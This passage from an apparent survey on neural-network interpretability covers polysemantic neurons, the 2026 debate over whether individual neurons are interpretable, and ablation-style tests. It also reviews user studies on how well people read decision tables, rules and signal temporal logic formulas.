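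A rule can be accurate even if it mislabels a polysemantic neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, but someone labels it "cat face" and extracts the rule "if cat face and fur, then pet". Cars have no fur, so the rule has high fidelity and nobody notices that the label is wrong. If another rule uses the same neuron alone, the reader will expect a cat when the network has received a car. The formula "cat face OR car front" would be correct in both rules, but it has the same form as "water OR river", and IoU does not distinguish an OR of related things from an OR of unrelated ones.

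The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Adler and colleagues found overlapping codes of this kind for planted clauses. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, since neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if one neuron has the value A + B and another has the value A − B, where A and B are unrelated concepts, each neuron responds to both concepts even though there are as many neurons as concepts. Half the sum of the two values is exactly A. Concept labels would therefore be exact for the right combinations of neurons but misleading for individual neurons.

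By 2023 the evidence against explaining networks one neuron at a time looked strong. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, meet a looser standard, which requires the explanation to account for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer an alternative. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies them to the early layers of that network, where they separate some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

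### The dispute of 2026

Nick Cammarata, who worked on both the InceptionV1 research and the GPT-2 explanations, now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he called it a "working hypothesis" that most neurons have a meaning people can understand and that superposition is the wrong explanation for the exceptions.

He describes the cat and car neuron as a detector of V-shapes. This is a better atom than "cat face OR car front" because it can be used to predict how the neuron responds to other objects. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The response to pool tables could not have been predicted from the list of two objects.

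Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original network were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the retrained one. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. If this holds generally, the atoms of a rule extracted from a small network would be less specific than those from a large network, but still meaningful.

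For many of the remaining cases he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final neuron seems to combine unrelated strings, and only its training history connects them. This suggests that finding the meaning of an atom sometimes requires measurements during training, which almost none of the rule-extraction studies make.

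His figures for language models come from preliminary audits. He calls the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity a pole, so one neuron can have two. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. For GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times reports that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, compared with the 1.7 percent that Cammarata's project had interpreted in 2023.

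The sample is large enough, since chance alone would shift the 70 percent by only about 4 points in either direction, but the comparison is a problem. The count of 5,203 neurons also works out to 1.7 percent, so the 2023 figure was probably the share of neurons for which a short automatic explanation captured more than half of the variation. Having one main meaning is a looser condition. A neuron could meet it while its weak responses vary for many other reasons, and it would then pass the new test and fail the old one. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, makes a similar objection to comparing 1.7 percent with the 90 percent for Qwen3-32B. Cammarata himself writes that the numbers depend on how far one looks into weak activity and on what counts as one thing. Measuring progress since 2023 would require applying one standard to both sets of explanations.

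Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as one meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A sufficiently abstract description can cover almost any list of things. Cammarata, quoted by thezvi, describes a neuron that responded to "pr" and to encoded web addresses that seemed meaningless until he decoded them and found words with "pr". This example is convincing, but a researcher who is free to translate, decode and generalise until something fits will nearly always find a link. So the description has to predict how the neuron responds to texts that weren't used to come up with it.

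Nanda's other objection applies even if every neuron has a clear meaning. As the Hindustan Times paraphrases it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but the logic is sound. Knowing that two neurons mean "pointed object" and "sock" does not tell us which of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of them, including XOR, a later neuron computes.

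Cammarata proposes studying the connections as well, and he expects each neuron that researchers understand to limit the possible explanations of its neighbours. This is reasonable, since the weights determine which of the 16 functions the later neuron computes. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but he presents that idea as highly speculative, and a complete description would face the difficulties of exact rules for large networks.

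### Switching neurons off and replacing their activity

A neuron, like those in *NEUROLOGIC*'s rules, can match a concept closely without affecting the network's answer. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, make the same point about probes, simple classifiers trained to detect information in a hidden layer. The point also applies to IoU, which compares a neuron only with the input.

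Mu and Andreas also edited images, pasting in objects that appeared in their formulas, and the network's answers changed in the way the formulas suggested. This tests whether the formulas help people predict the network's behavior, but it does not isolate the neuron that a formula describes, because a pasted object changes the activity of many neurons. NeSyFOLD replaces the layers after the last convolutional layer with its rules. The filters therefore determine the combined system's answer through the rules, but that does not establish that the original layers used the filters in the same way. The main evidence for the attention rules is how well they predict a feature's activity, not the result of an intervention.

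To test whether a neuron affects a network's output, researchers change its activity while keeping the input the same. If switching the neuron off changes the output, the output depended on that neuron for this input. If nothing changes, the neuron may still have contributed. Suppose an output unit turns on when its inputs sum to at least 1, and two active neurons each contribute 1. Switching off either neuron leaves a sum of 1, so the unit stays on, and testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Switching off both turns the unit off. The unit computes the OR of the two neurons, and finding this requires testing them together.

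*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports such interventions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations each time the network ran raised its error in predicting text by only 2.9 percent. This supports ignoring weak activity when turning neurons into atoms, but not reducing the rest to zeros and ones, because the remaining activations kept their exact strengths. An average over ordinary text could also hide a large effect on rare inputs.

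Tigges and colleagues then tested written descriptions of single neurons. Given a description, another language model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. However, the passages used for comparison were random text, which makes the task easy. For a "do it yourself" neuron, a harder and more informative test would be to distinguish passages that activate it from passages about home repairs that do not.

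In a stronger test, they switched a neuron off, which made the network worse, and then replaced its activity with what the description predicted for each token. Where the neuron is highly active, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The description therefore captures much of what the rest of the network uses, and a correlation in the data could not produce this result by itself. Language models also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single role or a clearly dominant one, but they call some "genuinely polysemantic".

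These descriptions are in ordinary language, so they are not yet logical models. They could supply the atoms for one, but then it matters whether an atom describes what activates a neuron or what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Written as a rule, this is "if password tool or fourth Gospel, then John", which joins unrelated conditions with an OR but has a single conclusion. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs did not mention "John".

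Shone and Dunlap tested such effects by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result doesn't show how often a neuron contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. Such a neuron would still need a different atom for each situation. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so one vocabulary of atoms might work for much of the network.

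They also found that one usually has to change many neurons before the network gets a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A rule for that fact could then have readable atoms but still be long. If the network gets the fact right as long as enough of these neurons are active, "at least M of N" would express the rule far more briefly than a list of ANDs.

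## Studies of whether people understand logical explanations

"At least 8 of these 20 neurons are active" is far shorter than the equivalent list of ANDs, but testing whether people understand it better requires an experiment with readers, which researchers rarely run. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7 percent, included a study with people. The keyword search may have missed some of these studies, but even five times as many would be less than 4 percent of the papers. *NeuroRule* (2026), for example, concludes that its extracted rule sets are "human-readable logic", but the findings it lists as support are about the rules and their accuracy, not readers.

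Some experiments test whether readers can predict a system's output, some test whether they can find its errors, and some ask readers how well they think they understand it. Good results on one measure do not guarantee good results on the others.

### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, whose conditions are weighted sums. It measured inexperienced users' accuracy, response time and confidence. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that Huysmans's participants worked on credit scoring, were more accurate with decision tables and preferred them.

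A decision table has a column for each combination of conditions, with the answer at the bottom. For A OR (B AND C), one column covers every case with A on, and the others cover the combinations of B and C with A off. Exactly one column fits each case, whereas someone reading a list of rules may have to check several. This may explain the result, but the format also limits how far the result extends, because a table without merged columns doubles in size with each added condition.

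### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Lage and colleagues kept the format of the rules fixed and varied their content. They ran six experiments, recruiting 150 people for each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After they excluded people who failed the practice questions, 52 to 70 remained in each experiment, for a total of 367 out of 900. The rules described which foods or medicines suited invented aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether changing one condition would affect whether a given recommendation was correct.

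| Change to the rules | Range tested | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2 to 5 terms | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2 to 5 repetitions | 1.9 seconds, not significant | 0.9 seconds, not significant |

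In the study by Lage and colleagues, a new concept is a combination of conditions that appears more than once in the rules. Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined the combination on a separate line and then referred to it by name than when they spelled it out each time. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. Extracted rules often contain such definitions, for example "exception 1" in NeSyFOLD's rules or the hidden neurons that MofN describes one by one. Replacing each name with its definition would make the rules longer but might make them quicker to read. Studies that measure the size of a rule set by counting rules would not detect this effect of separate definitions.

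None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which they think is why harder rules slowed participants down instead of causing errors. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth as high for questions about a changed condition as for predictions. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change is asking the harder kind of question.

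People wrote these rules by hand, so the experiments tested how well participants could read rules, not how accurately the rules described a model. *RuleMatrix* (2018) instead used a list of 20 rules extracted from a classifier, each with one to three conditions, and displayed it as an interactive matrix. Participants answered most questions about the classifier's behaviour correctly and took about 15 minutes to complete 12 tasks. They were slower when they had to compare several rules.

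### Predicting a neural network from rules

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test rule explanations of neural networks on people. In the most direct one, *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small networks to classify mushrooms or wines by six attributes. One group of participants saw a decision tree as the explanation, another saw the weights of a linear formula, and a third saw both. The researchers selected inputs for which the explanation agreed with the network 90 percent of the time. The 340 participants each made 40 predictions, some with the explanation in view and some from memory.

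With the tree in view, participants correctly predicted the network's answer for 78.7 percent of the mushrooms and 74.8 percent of the wines. From memory, they were correct for 63.9 percent of both, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90 percent, so some of the errors came from the tree and others from the participants. Making the tree three levels deep instead of two had no significant effect.

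The weights were easier to remember. Participants who had learned them did not predict significantly worse from memory, scoring 72.3 percent for wines. For mushrooms, however, participants who could see the explanation did clearly better with the tree (78.7 percent) than with the weights (65.6 percent). Rawshan and colleagues note that the mushroom data are less linear, which suits a tree. A logical explanation is therefore not always the easiest to read, even for the same kind of network.

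Participants then had to change one attribute so that the network's answer changed. For wines, 26.8 percent of attempts succeeded with the tree and 43.6 percent with the weights. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant. Some participants may have read the tree correctly and still failed. Suppose the tree tests whether alcohol is above 11 percent, but the network changes its answer for a particular wine only at 11.5. Someone who raises the alcohol from 10.8 to 11.1 has applied the tree correctly, but the network's answer stays the same. Rawshan and colleagues found that participants with trees made smaller changes, and that simulated readers succeeded more often with larger ones. A fidelity of 90 percent on the selected inputs did not measure how far the tree's thresholds were from the network's.

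Even perfect fidelity would not guarantee that people understand an explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people predicted the decisions of a simulated AI from explanations that were 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent correct. The explanations resembled scores for the importance of each part of the input, not rules. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who predicted accurately, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did well above chance. If rules have the same effect, an average such as 78.7 percent could combine high scores from people who understand the tree with low scores from people who do not.

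Explanations that don't meet a logical standard can also help people predict what a model will do. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a 2018 study in which explanations from a method called Anchors let users predict a classifier's behaviour on new inputs with less effort and higher precision. When Bassan and colleagues checked whether Anchors explanations were sufficient, they usually were not.

### Judging everything a formula allows

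A reader can predict one output by following the rules for one input, but to find errors, they have to consider all the behaviour that the rules permit. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this with formulas for a robot's movements. The formulas were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which has operators for time, such as "throughout this period" and "at least once in this period". Each formula described plans for the blue team in capture the flag, and participants had to judge whether every plan that satisfied it would win.

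For example, a formula might require blue to be at the flag at least once in the first 20 steps and at home at least once in the first 30. If blue starts at home, it has already met the second requirement, so the formula permits a plan in which blue never returns. The formula seems to describe fetching the flag and bringing it back, and a reader who stops after imagining one winning plan will not notice the problem.

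The 62 participants each judged 30 formulas by choosing one of three answers: every permitted plan wins, no plan satisfies the formula, or some permitted plan loses. On average they were right 45 percent of the time. Half of the formulas were valid, so always answering "every permitted plan wins" would have scored about 50 percent. Participants were biased towards that answer. They usually judged valid formulas correctly but usually misjudged formulas that allowed blue to lose, which is the dangerous mistake when checking a system for safety.

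Siu and colleagues presented each formula in symbols, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot have been the main obstacle. The advantage of decision tables in the credit-scoring study may not apply to this task, because searching through all possible plans is hard in any layout. Longer formulas did not cause significantly more errors, but even the longest had only 49 symbols.

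### Experience and practice

Thirteen of the participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Familiarity correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28). These participants were very confident, and equally so whether their answers were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Vinter and others on computer scientists trained in Z, another formal language. These experts sometimes replaced logical reasoning with everyday habits, especially when formulas referred to real things. Years of experience predicted their accuracy best, while short courses helped them read formulas but not interpret them correctly.

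In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether practice within one session would help people judge whether a formula was valid. Before answering, two groups had to construct three winning plans if they thought the formula was valid, or one losing plan if they did not. One of these groups also received feedback on whether each plan satisfied the formula. A control group only gave answers.

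| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. After Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up, each group had only 13 to 15 members, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement of 5 points. Scores were higher than in the earlier experiment, but this is not evidence of learning because participants chose between two answers instead of three.

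The participants' plans help explain why practice had so little effect. When a formula was invalid, their plans satisfied it more often when their answers were wrong than when they were right. Someone who correctly constructs three winning plans has understood the formula well enough to follow it, but has not ruled out a fourth plan that satisfies the formula and loses.

### The feeling of understanding

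Ratings of understanding are the easiest of the three measures to collect and the least reliable. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants in a study of loan decisions described rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand. These comments do not show that the participants could predict a decision or notice a bad one. Rawshan and colleagues decided not to model self-reported measures because earlier research had often found them uncorrelated with objective tests of understanding.

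Lage and colleagues found that participants gave higher ratings to explanations they could use faster. But participants were paid by the task on Mechanical Turk, so they may have preferred these explanations because they could earn more per hour.

The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based explanations often increased people's reliance on AI predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. A clear rule may make people feel that they understand a prediction, so they miss errors they would otherwise have checked for. The survey also reports that user studies often give inconsistent results across measures such as trust and understanding.

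### Who took part

Most participants do not resemble the people who would use these explanations at work. Lage and colleagues and Rawshan and colleagues both recruited online and excluded many people who failed comprehension questions (300 of 640 for Rawshan and colleagues), so their results probably overestimate how well the general public would do. A loan officer or doctor would have more time, more at stake and knowledge of the subject. That knowledge could help them notice an absurd rule, but the experiments with Z suggest that it could also lead people to reason about what usually happens instead of what the formula permits.

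Hurley and colleagues propose testing people whose job is to find exceptions, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. An auditor examining a bank's neural network belongs to this group and might do considerably better than the volunteers.

The explanations in these studies were also simpler than many that researchers extract from networks. Their atoms were familiar quantities, such as alcohol content, or categories that the experiment defined. None asked people to read conditionals with exceptions, reduction axioms or rules over hidden neurons, so there is no direct evidence about how well people understand those.

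### Formulas for machines to check

Formulas can be useful even if people misread them, because a program can check them. A solver can search for an input that breaks a rule, and Lean can verify a proof about every network of a certain type. Neither stops after finding one winning plan. A program could have answered every question in both STL experiments, since Siu, Hurley and their colleagues needed objectively correct answers to score the participants.

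Machine checking also reduces how much people have to read. When a rule fails, the solver returns a single counterexample, which is probably easier for most people to understand than a full list of rules. Hurley and colleagues similarly suggest that programs could show people edge cases where a system meets its formal requirements but does something its users do not want.

This works only if someone has labelled the atoms correctly and the formula expresses what people want. Hurley and colleagues distinguish verification, which tests a system against its requirements, from validation, which tests whether those requirements are the right ones. They cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who says that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in carrying them out. In the flag example, a program could prove that a robot always satisfies the formula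 even if the robot never returns home. A person has to notice that the formula is missing a condition, and participants did this badly.
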